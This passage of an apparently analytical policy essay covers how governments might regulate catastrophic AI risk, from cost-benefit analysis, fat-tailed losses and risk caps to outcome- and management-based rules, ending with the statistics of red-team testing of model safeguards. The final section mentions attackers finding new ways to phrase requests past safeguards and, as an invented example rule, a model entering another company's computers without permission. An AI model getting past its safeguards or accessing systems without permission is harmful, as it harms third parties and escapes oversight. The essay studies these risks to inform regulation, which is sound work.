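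The method also has a technical weakness, because studies of the value of life measure how people respond to very small risks. A 1% risk is a thousand times larger than a 1 in 100,000 risk, and people's willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion because their money is limited. The method gives little guidance on which policy to adopt. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest far more against the threat, but notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending. A case for spending 1% of GDP does not by itself justify licensing auditors or publishing safety frameworks, because each measure would have to reduce the risk by enough to justify its share of the spending.

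*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction and reaches a cautious conclusion. Its model assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, yet finds that a planner acting for everyone should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can stop development, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even if that risk is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. The 0.28% cutoff is low partly because the model assumes that people value extra consumption less as they grow richer, so even enormous growth adds only moderately to their welfare, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

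### Fat tails and unlimited losses

An expected value can also depend almost entirely on the rarest events. In the made-up example below, each loss is ten times as large as the one before and one-fifth as likely:

| Loss | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 0.04% | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.008% | $80 million |
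| $10 trillion | 0.0016% | $160 million |

The total is $310 million, and more than half comes from the last row. Adding a row for a $100 trillion loss would raise the total to $630 million. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. If the probabilities in the table fell faster, to one-twentieth at each step, the total would stay below $20 million no matter how many rows were added. Experts would struggle to tell these two patterns apart, because the patterns differ most in the probabilities of events that have never happened.

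*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains how the economist Martin Weitzman applied this to climate policy. Climate scientists gave a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which implied a 5% chance of more than five. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than six degrees, but if the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1%.

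In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman combined such tails with the common economic assumption that a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. In the usual equations, the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, the expected harm becomes infinite, and society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the risk.

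William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and people regard a complete loss of consumption as infinitely bad. Anyone with those preferences would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of a lethal asteroid, and real societies do not behave that way. Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal but denied that it makes ordinary analysis useless.

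His reply rebuts the claim that the loss is infinite, but officials still have to choose a finite limit on the losses they count. Phillips-Robins agrees that extinction cannot be infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in return for other things. He cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction and notes that many other estimates are far higher. In the table above, raising the limit from $10 trillion to $100 trillion doubles the value of eliminating the risk, so an agency that publishes only one total hides the assumption behind it.

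### Precaution, risk caps and the value of waiting

Under maximin, a decision-maker ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The precautionary principle is a looser version, under which governments act against a grave threat even if they cannot estimate how likely it is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defends precaution because extinction, unlike the side effects of a drug, is permanent and global. It suggests slowing AI development until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century.

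Taken literally, maximin forbids too much. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of causing widespread harm that the trials missed. Under maximin, the regulator would have to reject it. He also adopts Sunstein's best-known objection to precaution, that acting and not acting often both risk catastrophe. AI might cause a pandemic or help to stop one, so the principle forbids both building it and not building it. Maximin also often gives no answer, because no available policy rules out the worst case entirely.

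Defenders of precaution can reply that they would apply it only to threats above some level of plausibility, but Phillips-Robins points out that they would then still need a probability.

British safety law has a more practical form of precaution. Operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this approach for frontier AI because the severity of an existential catastrophe would otherwise appear infinite in a standard risk assessment. The approach shifts attention from the size of the catastrophe to the next available safeguard, which engineers know more about, but someone must still judge how much risk that safeguard removes.

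A government could also cap the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to limit the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example to 1% a month, with outside assessors judging whether it complies. At that limit, one company could create a risk of about 11% over a year. The target of 0.001% per century is about a million times stricter. Both proposals come from people who take the danger seriously, so a government that adopts a cap must still decide how strict to make it. The assessors would also have to estimate the same probability that officials were unable to estimate.

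Opponents of early regulation also argue from uncertainty. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses the idea of a real option from finance, where a company may gain by postponing an investment until it knows more. Legislators who pass AI bills early, on this view, risk locking in the wrong rules. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, adds that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery. In other work, Gans finds that liability after the harm often works better than restrictions in advance, depending on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits.

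These arguments are persuasive for harms that are visible, limited and reversible, such as those from a biased hiring tool, but weaker for catastrophes. People cannot learn from a disaster they do not survive, and no company could pay damages of $10 trillion. Waiting preserves options only if any harm done in the meantime can be reversed.

For that reason, Gibson and Tang use real options to argue for regulation that officials can expand, revise or abandon as evidence arrives. *Radical Optionality* suggests that governments avoid heavy rules for now but build the expertise and legal powers to act quickly later. Incident reporting fits this approach because it is fairly cheap and produces information. A legislature can also limit the harm from a mistaken rule by including a sunset clause.

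### Keeping the effects separate

Officials can also use a multi-criteria appraisal, which avoids converting everything into money. They score each option on several measures, such as safety and innovation, and weight the scores. Suppose a strict rule scores 9 for safety and 3 for innovation, while a mild rule scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the mild rule scores higher overall, by 6.5 to 6. If safety counts for 60%, the strict rule scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.2. Like prices, the weights determine how much each measure counts against the others, and most readers will find them harder to question than a dollar figure.

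An assessment is more transparent if it shows the effects side by side without adding them up. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports its modelled risk of catastrophe separately from the value of AI services that customers lose. A minister can then see how much of that value customers would lose for each reduction in risk, and take responsibility for the choice.

Phillips-Robins would combine numbers with a written case. He worries about what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of a vast loss outweighs every ordinary benefit. For example, some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. If analysts put a high enough price on extinction, that suggestion alone would justify banning accelerators. He argues that more extreme estimates of a rule's benefits are more likely to be wrong, so analysts should give them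 less weight and rely more on what they know about similar policies. If the case for a rule depends on a very small probability of a very large loss, he wants the agency to explain in ordinary terms how the rule would help. For a frontier AI rule, the agency could name the dangerous capability, the test that would reveal it and the action that would follow.

### Whether invented probabilities can justify any rule

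A sceptic can object to the whole exercise as follows:

1. No data show whether the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is nearer to 1% or to one in a billion.
2. There is no agreed upper limit on the loss, and one minimum estimate for extinction is $600 trillion.
3. At that figure, a rule costing $100 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by one in 6 million.
4. Nobody could ever show that a rule fails to achieve such a small reduction.
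5. The test would therefore approve any rule of that cost, including a useless one.

The sceptic can add that the same arithmetic supports opposite policies. If AI might prevent a pandemic that would end civilisation, a subsidy to speed up AI can be justified as easily as a rule to slow it down. An agency can choose whichever story suits it and present the result as analysis, while regulated firms bear real compliance costs.

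Some scholars share this distrust of the numbers. Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think it misleading to attach probabilities to pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer.

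The usual reply is that officials cannot avoid the question. A government that rejects the $100 million rule acts as if the rule would cut the probability of a $100 billion loss by less than 0.1 percentage points, and one that adopts it acts as if the cut would be larger. Phillips-Robins compares this to someone at a kerb, who may decline to bet on the traffic but still has to cross or stay put. Sunstein makes the similar point that officials end up spending a specific amount on what they protect, whether or not they state a value for it.

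The reply is correct about what a decision implies, but that doesn't make a guess reliable. Two officials can both admit that they are guessing and still have no evidence to settle their disagreement. For losses on the scale of extinction, the sceptic is largely right, because almost any rule passes the test, so it cannot distinguish good rules from bad ones.

The objection is weaker for smaller catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack with AI help is 1%, the $100 million rule has to prevent one such attack in ten to justify its cost. Security specialists could debate whether it would, using evidence such as tests of whether a developer's safeguards stop skilled attackers. An agency could guard against abuse by reporting results for several sizes of loss, so that readers can see whether a rule is worth its cost only when extinction is included. It could also hold claims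 about lost benefits to the same standard of proof as claims about catastrophes.

### Livermore's case for changing the procedure

In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), written for LawAI, law professor Michael Livermore accepts that discounting and the valuation of extinction need work, but he thinks the larger problem is that nobody has to calculate the cost of inaction when an agency ignores a danger. US agencies assess a rule only after they have decided to propose one. OIRA then checks the proposal, and courts review the result.

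Livermore argues that agency heads have little to gain from new rules, which bring years of paperwork, lawsuits and criticism. Some economists expect agencies to regulate whenever they can because officials want bigger budgets and more power, but Livermore replies that an agency head's pay does not rise with the budget. He expects agencies to neglect catastrophic risks in particular. Often no agency is clearly responsible for them, most of the people at risk cannot vote because they are foreigners or not yet born, and people find small probabilities hard to think about. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike looks negligible within a presidential term but adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

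He proposes that the president order a Catastrophic Risk Review, led by OIRA with other agencies and open to public comment. It would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. These could include rules, research funding and new legislation. There are precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies about a dozen letters urging them to act, including one that encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to require trans-fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, agencies searched their existing rules for possible improvements and found several hundred.

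Livermore's argument about procedure is convincing. The frontier laws fit his account, since no American agency had to assess the cost of leaving frontier models unregulated. But the precedents involved familiar harms with good data. A review of AI would face the same disputed probabilities, and OIRA, which he describes as badly overstretched, would have to resolve them. A president who opposed regulation could also ignore the findings or never order the review.

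Phillips-Robins's complementary plan would add guidance on catastrophic risks to Circular A-4 and have each relevant agency send OIRA a yearly report on the risks in its field, with expert estimates and proposals. He wrote it to help carry out a regulatory-review memorandum that President Biden issued in 2021. Since then, the White House has gone back to the 2003 version of the circular and now mainly instructs agencies to repeal rules.

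### Whether cost-benefit duties could stop a federal frontier rule

Lisa Robinson of Harvard explains that Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993. If an agency wrote rules for frontier developers, a poor assessment could in principle stop those rules at the agency, at OIRA or in court.

An impact assessment would probably not block a rule by itself. Agencies often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule, and its quality varies from a few pages of description to hundreds of pages of modelling. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA formally sends back fewer than 1%. OIRA also works for the president, so it is unlikely to block a rule the president wants.

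Courts are a greater danger. Judges strike down roughly 30% of the rules that opponents challenge, but usually because the agency exceeded its legal authority or failed to follow procedure. They can also reject an assessment as "arbitrary and capricious", though agencies can generally avoid this by giving reasons for their assumptions. But in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court threw out a rule on shareholder nominations because the securities regulator had assessed its economic effects badly. Congress had specifically told that regulator to consider efficiency and competition.

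In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright*. Under that doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They now decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling does not directly make judges stricter about cost-benefit analysis, and the Court said that review of an agency's factual and policy judgments should remain deferential. In 2025, in a case about a railway's environmental impact statement, the Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail such studies need.

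An agency that relied on an old, general law would therefore be more vulnerable to a legal challenge over its authority than over its cost-benefit analysis. The Commerce Department based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote for military supplies. The FRONTIER Act would give an agency much stronger legal authority because Congress would have written it for frontier AI.

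Executive policy since January 2025 is a more immediate obstacle. President Trump revoked the order that had raised the threshold for a full assessment to $200 million, so rules with yearly effects of $100 million or more again require one. In February 2025 he extended OIRA's review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. His requirement that agencies repeal ten rules for each new one could also stop a frontier AI rule. It exempts rules on national security functions, though, and an agency might be able to describe a rule about AI-assisted weapons that way.

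Congress could remove much of the uncertainty when it writes the law. If it requires the new Under Secretary to show that each rule's benefits exceed its costs, companies can challenge every assumed probability in court. If it instead orders the Under Secretary to set audit standards by a certain date, the agency will mainly have to show that its standards are reasonable.

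## Outcome-based rules and the other ways to write a duty

OSHA's silica rule contains an outcome-based limit on dust, a prescriptive table of methods and a management-based duty to write a plan. Drafters can also use a broad principle, which states an aim and leaves people to work out what it requires.

Suppose that officials want to prevent leaks at factories that store chlorine, a toxic gas. They could write the duty in four ways (the figures are invented):

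- Prescriptive rule: "Fit every tank with a double steel wall and an automatic shut-off valve."
- Outcome-based rule: "Release no more than one kilogram of chlorine in any 24 hours."
- Management-based rule: "Study how each tank could leak, write procedures to prevent it, train staff to follow them, and record and correct any failure."
- Broad principle: "Store chlorine safely."

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by when they intervene in a firm's work. A management-based rule intervenes when the firm plans, a prescriptive rule when it acts, and an outcome-based rule when its actions have had their effect. The terms vary widely. Coglianese and Lazer call prescriptive rules technology-based, while Montgomery and McLaughlin, who advise US agencies on moving away from such rules, call them design standards. Most writers call outcome-based rules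 performance standards.

Disclosure rules are harder to classify. Coglianese and Lazer treat them as a simple kind of management-based rule if they are meant to make managers notice the harm their firm does. If they are meant to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and drafters still have to choose how to require it.

### How specific a rule should be

A rule can fix a method or a result, and either kind can be vague or specific. "Store chlorine safely" is a vague outcome-based rule, and the one-kilogram limit is a specific one. "Use suitable equipment" is a vague rule about method. A limit on results can be as exact as any list of equipment, though people who confuse the two distinctions tend to assume that a rule about results must be loose.

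Outcome-based rules also differ in how close the required outcome is to the goal, as Coglianese (2017) points out in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. A rule to prevent silica disease could require the goal itself, that no worker gets the disease. OSHA's limit on silica dust in the air is one step away from that goal, and a laboratory test of extractor fans would be further away.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide their content. Officials decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides afterwards what the law required. Standards in this sense are different from performance standards and technical standards. A standard costs less to write than a rule but more to apply, because someone has to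 work out its meaning in each case.

Specific rules therefore suit conduct that happens often. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $10,000 per case. The two cost the same at 200 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Kaplow also counts what people spend to find out what the law requires. If legal advice is expensive, they may guess instead, and a vague law then guides them badly.

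The British legal scholar Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) examines principles, the vague end of the range. Principles let firms choose how to comply, but firms that fear being punished in hindsight ask for guidance, which can grow into the detailed rulebook that the principles were meant to replace. Firms become timid if the regulator punishes honest mistakes harshly, and they ignore the principle if it rarely punishes anyone. Black also argues that the approach depends on trust between regulator and firm, although its supporters expect it to create that trust.

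Before the banking crisis, Britain's financial regulator relied heavily on principles, including a duty to treat customers fairly. In 2009 its chief executive said that the approach does not work with people who have no principles.

### When a rule about results can work

The main argument for outcome-based rules is cost. Firms usually know more than officials about their own operations, so they can find the cheapest way to reach a required result, or invent a better one. A prescriptive rule removes their reason to look for either. But firms have little motive to use their knowledge for the public's benefit unless officials can check the result.

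Coglianese and Lazer base their advice on how costly the result is to measure and how similar the firms are:

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Result is cheap to measure | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Outcome-based |
| Result is costly to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

They present this as a general guide, since good management may sometimes achieve more than any standard equipment even where firms are alike.

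An outcome-based rule works under four conditions. Officials must be able to measure the result, or something that closely tracks it. They must see it early enough to prevent most of the harm. They must be able to trace it to a particular firm. And the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed what the firm saves by breaking the rule. If a firm saves $10 million and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than $50 million. A firm with only $30 million in assets cannot pay that, so the threat will not deter it.

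### Tradable limits on sulphur dioxide

The US programme against acid rain met all four conditions. Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which acidifies rain and forms fine particles that damage the lungs. In 1990 Congress capped the stations' total emissions, with a final limit of 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The government issued tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A station could clean its smoke, burn coal with less sulphur or buy allowances from a station that had cut its emissions further.

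Trading lowers the total cost because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Suppose one plant can cut emissions for $100 a ton and another for $500. If each has to cut 10,000 tons, they spend $6 million between them. If the first plant cuts all 20,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second, the same reduction costs $2 million.

Officials could rely on the results because monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and every chimney had a known owner. A company without enough allowances at the end of the year had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and give up allowances from the following year. In the programme's early years an allowance usually sold for less than $200, so complying cost far less than the penalty.

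The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in their 2013 history of the programme that emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. The cap did not cause all of this fall. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. Trading also lets a plant pay to avoid local reductions, so area-wide limits can leave "hot spots" of pollution, as May (2004) notes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*.

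### Volkswagen and the emissions test

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited the nitrogen oxides that diesel cars could emit, but it tested compliance mainly in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise the test and run cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The company escaped detection for nearly seven years, until researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust as they were driven. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion.

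*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes an earlier case of alleged cheating on EPA emissions tests. In the 1990s, the EPA tested truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Manufacturers built engines that passed, but allegedly programmed the onboard computers to change the fuel mix after a period on the open road. Coglianese and Nash put the excess pollution at more than a million tons and cite an estimate that it may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

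In 1998 the truck-engine makers agreed to pay $83 million, then the EPA's largest settlement of its kind. The penalty was still small for the harm done. It came to less than $83 per excess ton, while a power company would have owed $2,000 for a ton of sulphur dioxide. This comparison understates what the manufacturers paid, because they also had to spend much more on cleaner engines.

Firms can legally pass a test while defeating its purpose. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. The first US standard required testing only whether children could open them. Companies met it with caps that many adults also struggled to open, and some frustrated adults left the bottles open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test for adults. Officials also first tested air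 bags with dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults.

A regulator can make a test harder to defeat by varying it or by checking performance in ordinary use. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions not covered by the standard test, and the European Union began requiring road tests. Regulators have to keep looking for evasion because engineers can design a product to pass any fixed test.

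These scandals do not show how often outcome-based rules fail, because rules that work attract little attention. Firms can also cheat on prescriptive rules, for example by disconnecting a required device once the inspector has left. Coglianese complains that the arguments for outcome-based regulation are mostly theoretical and that researchers have produced little evidence on its strengths or weaknesses.

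### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with an outcome-based code that took effect in January 1993. The government wanted cheaper and more inventive construction. Builders could still follow approved methods, but they could also propose an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice or comparison with the approved documents suggested that it would meet the code.

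Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, describes homes with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene. Many had no gap behind the skin to drain water, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber for the frame. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into cracks in the skin. The water stayed in the walls and rotted the timber.

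*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) attributes this to a series of small changes, made separately and for different reasons, that removed one defence against damp after another. The people involved had little physical testing to go on and relied on expectations about how the new designs would perform.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes and a cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$269,000 per home.

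The code failed all four conditions. It was vague about keeping out moisture, and May reports that neither councils nor private certifiers could judge the new wall systems. The act did not specify inspections during construction. The damage was hidden inside walls, so builders had put up thousands of similar homes before anyone recognised the pattern. Responsibility was also unclear. According to Layton, a 2009 government review found that many designers thought the builder had to meet the code, while builders thought the council did.

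The threat of paying for the damage was weak because many of the building firms had closed by the time owners sued. Under New Zealand law each negligent party could be liable for the whole loss, so councils, which could raise money from local taxes, often paid the closed firms' shares. The central government later offered to pay 25% of approved repair costs, and participating councils another 25%, if owners gave up their claims against both.

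Outcome-based regulation was not the only cause of the leaks. Developers could choose between a council and a private certifier, and May describes a race to the bottom as they looked for the most lenient approval. In other work, May concluded that the leaks would probably have occurred under the old prescriptive rules too, but that officials would have caught them before they became a crisis. Places with very different rules, such as British Columbia, had similar trouble with new materials and moisture.

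Layton makes a bolder objection, that the reform may have been worth its cost despite the leaks. He converts the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices and discounts it at 8% a year, because repairs would continue until about 2020. He then removes tax and the leaks he thinks would have happened anyway, adds an allowance for other buildings, and arrives at NZ$1.43 billion. Builders put up NZ$77.44 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so an average productivity gain of about 1.8% would have covered the loss.

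But Layton discounts the repairs and not the building work. If the work was spread evenly over those years, discounting it the same way raises the required gain to about 3.5%. He also leaves out illness and stress, as he acknowledges, and has no measurement of the actual gain. His calculation shows that the repair bill differs from the net cost of the reform, but it does not show that the reform's benefits exceeded its costs.

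Two official inquiries into the leaks supported keeping the outcome-based approach. The new system introduced in 2004 was still outcome-based but more conservative, according to Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010). Zuccollo and Hensen add that a law that allows wide experimentation needs a plan for large losses that fall on a few people, because politicians will otherwise improvise one with taxpayers' money.

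Insurance is an obvious candidate, because it can pay after the builder has gone and gives insurers a reason to inspect risky work. But insurers may withdraw cover in a crisis. When the scale of the leaks became clear, they stopped covering private certifiers. The certifiers could not legally work without insurance, and many went out of business.

The building code and the emissions test failed in opposite ways. New Zealand's code required sound buildings, so officials did not learn that it had failed until buildings rotted. The EPA could run its laboratory test before a car went on sale, but the test was a poor proxy for clean air, and manufacturers passed it without reducing pollution on the road. A required outcome closer to the real goal is harder to game but usually takes longer to observe. The sulphur programme largely avoided this trade-off because its monitors measured emissions as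 they left the chimney.

### What management-based rules have achieved

Drafters who cannot measure results well often turn to management-based rules. The best-known example is a food safety system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. US meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, but this could not detect bacteria, and laboratory results often arrive after fresh meat has to leave the factory. From 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to identify each point where contamination could occur, set a limit there (such as a temperature), monitor it and record what they did when something went wrong.

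Coglianese and Lazer report that the share of samples with Salmonella then fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from the seven main food-borne bacteria that US health officials tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. The department had set numerical limits for Salmonella alongside the planning duty, so it is hard to credit the plans alone.

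Many of the plans were poor. Officials who reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. Inspectors were present at every plant, but they were trained to check whether staff followed a plan and could not judge whether the plan was good. In the two largest inspection offices, officials expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

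Seafood plants come under a different regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, which could inspect them only about once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector only reviewed the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply, although sanitary practices had improved.

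Coglianese and Lazer point out that a management-based rule is meant to use what a firm knows about its own hazards, but a hazard that only the firm can recognise is also the easiest to leave out of the plan. The firm has a reason to omit it if the remedy is expensive. Private auditors can add expertise, but they may go easy on the clients who pay them.

The early evidence on chemical safety is weaker. OSHA adopted a rule in 1992 that requires firms to analyse how dangerous processes could fail, and the EPA followed in 1996 with a similar rule to protect the public. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but that period began five years before OSHA's rule, so the decline is weak evidence of what either rule achieved.

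Massachusetts went less far, requiring firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plan. The state reported that their use of such chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and toxic emissions fell by 87%. But many other New England states also did better than the national average without comparable programmes.

Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, made a stronger comparison in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), using data on more than 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in 14 states with planning laws to plants elsewhere. Releases of toxic chemicals fell further at plants covered by the laws, but the difference faded after about six years. One plausible reason is that the first plans uncovered cheap improvements that also saved firms money, and few of those remained later. That fits Coglianese and Lazer's view that a duty to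 plan is enough only where the firm's interests largely match the public's. Where the remedy costs the firm more than it saves, officials must also make sure the firm carries out its plan.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks of frontier AI as poorly understood and rapidly evolving. For frontier AI, the choice among these rules depends first on whether anyone can measure a model's safety before or after its release.

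## Whether safety outcomes can be measured before and after a model is deployed

A supporter of outcome-based rules for frontier AI could argue as follows:

1. Legislators can define the result they want to prevent.
2. A regulator can detect that result early enough to limit the harm.
3. The regulator can trace it to a particular developer.
4. The penalty makes failure more expensive than prevention.
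5. The law can therefore prohibit the result and leave the method to developers, who know their models best.

All four premises held for sulphur dioxide from power stations. Whether they hold for frontier models depends on which outcome the law specifies and on whether the model is still in training, in use inside the company or available to the public.

### What a rule could target between capability and harm

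Several things usually have to happen before a model harms anyone. The model must be capable of something dangerous. Its safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, must fail. Someone must act on what the model produces, or the model must act by itself, and the act must do damage. Legislators could set a limit at any of these points (the rules below are invented):

| Point in the chain | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
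|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Do not release a model that completes more than 10% of this computer-attack test." | The same skills help people defend computers |
| Safeguards | "Refuse at least 99.99% of requests for help with an attack." | Attackers keep finding new ways to ask |
| Incident | "Let no model enter another company's computers without permission." | Officials may hear of it late or never |
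| Damage | "Pay for all the harm your model causes." | The harm has already happened |

A limit on an early step in the chain from a model to harm does not determine how much harm results. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with an attack, the safeguards fail 1% of the time, and one in 20 of the people who get help succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 a year. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, the number falls to 0.05. If it instead publishes the weights and all 1,000 people remove the safeguards, the number rises to 50. Developers can test the failure rate, but nobody knows how many attackers there are or how many would succeed.

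Some developers already tie their own precautions to capability. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards it added as a result. Completing an attack in a fair test is strong evidence that a model has that capability, whereas failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. A regulator can therefore rely on a capability test more safely to trigger extra duties than to clear a model for release.

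### How many tests would show that a model is safe

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each test and the tests are independent. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n tests with no failures, a regulator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in a million.

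*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to public collections of test prompts for AI models. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. The last row below extends Kaur's figures with the same formula.

| True failure rate | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts |
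|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 99.9% |

Existing tests are therefore large enough to detect common failures, since seven of the eight collections Kaur examined have more than 299 prompts. But a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly pass AdvBench, and if people made 100 million such requests a day, it would fail 10,000 times.

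Running three million short prompts is practical if software can grade the answers. If an expert had to spend five minutes on each answer, grading would take 250,000 hours. Tests of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, take even longer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, needs about 1,000 runs for its main set of tasks, and these usually take at least one to two weeks. At 1,000 runs a week, three million would take about 58 years.

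For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes avoid running billions of tests to show that failures are rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would take about three billion runs to show a one-in-a-billion failure rate, then describes how to prove mathematically that most inputs are safe and test only the rest. No comparable proof exists for a frontier model because researchers do not understand its internal workings well enough.

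The rule of 3/n also assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and test collections often meet neither assumption. Test writers tend to produce many variations of one request, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. The tests then provide only about half as much information as the same number of independent tests, so a regulator would need nearly six million tests.

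Developers also report results in ways that obscure the failure rate. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A regulator would need that figure because users receive individual responses. Prompts need to be tested repeatedly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that one small model failed about 5.5% of the time even with the random element in its output set to zero. Testing each prompt only once or a few times had put the failure rate near zero.

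Kaur checked whether test prompts resemble real ones by comparing two collections of them with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot users. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the result does not show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of requests from real attackers, and without one, a regulator cannot confirm that three million tests represent what attackers would ask.

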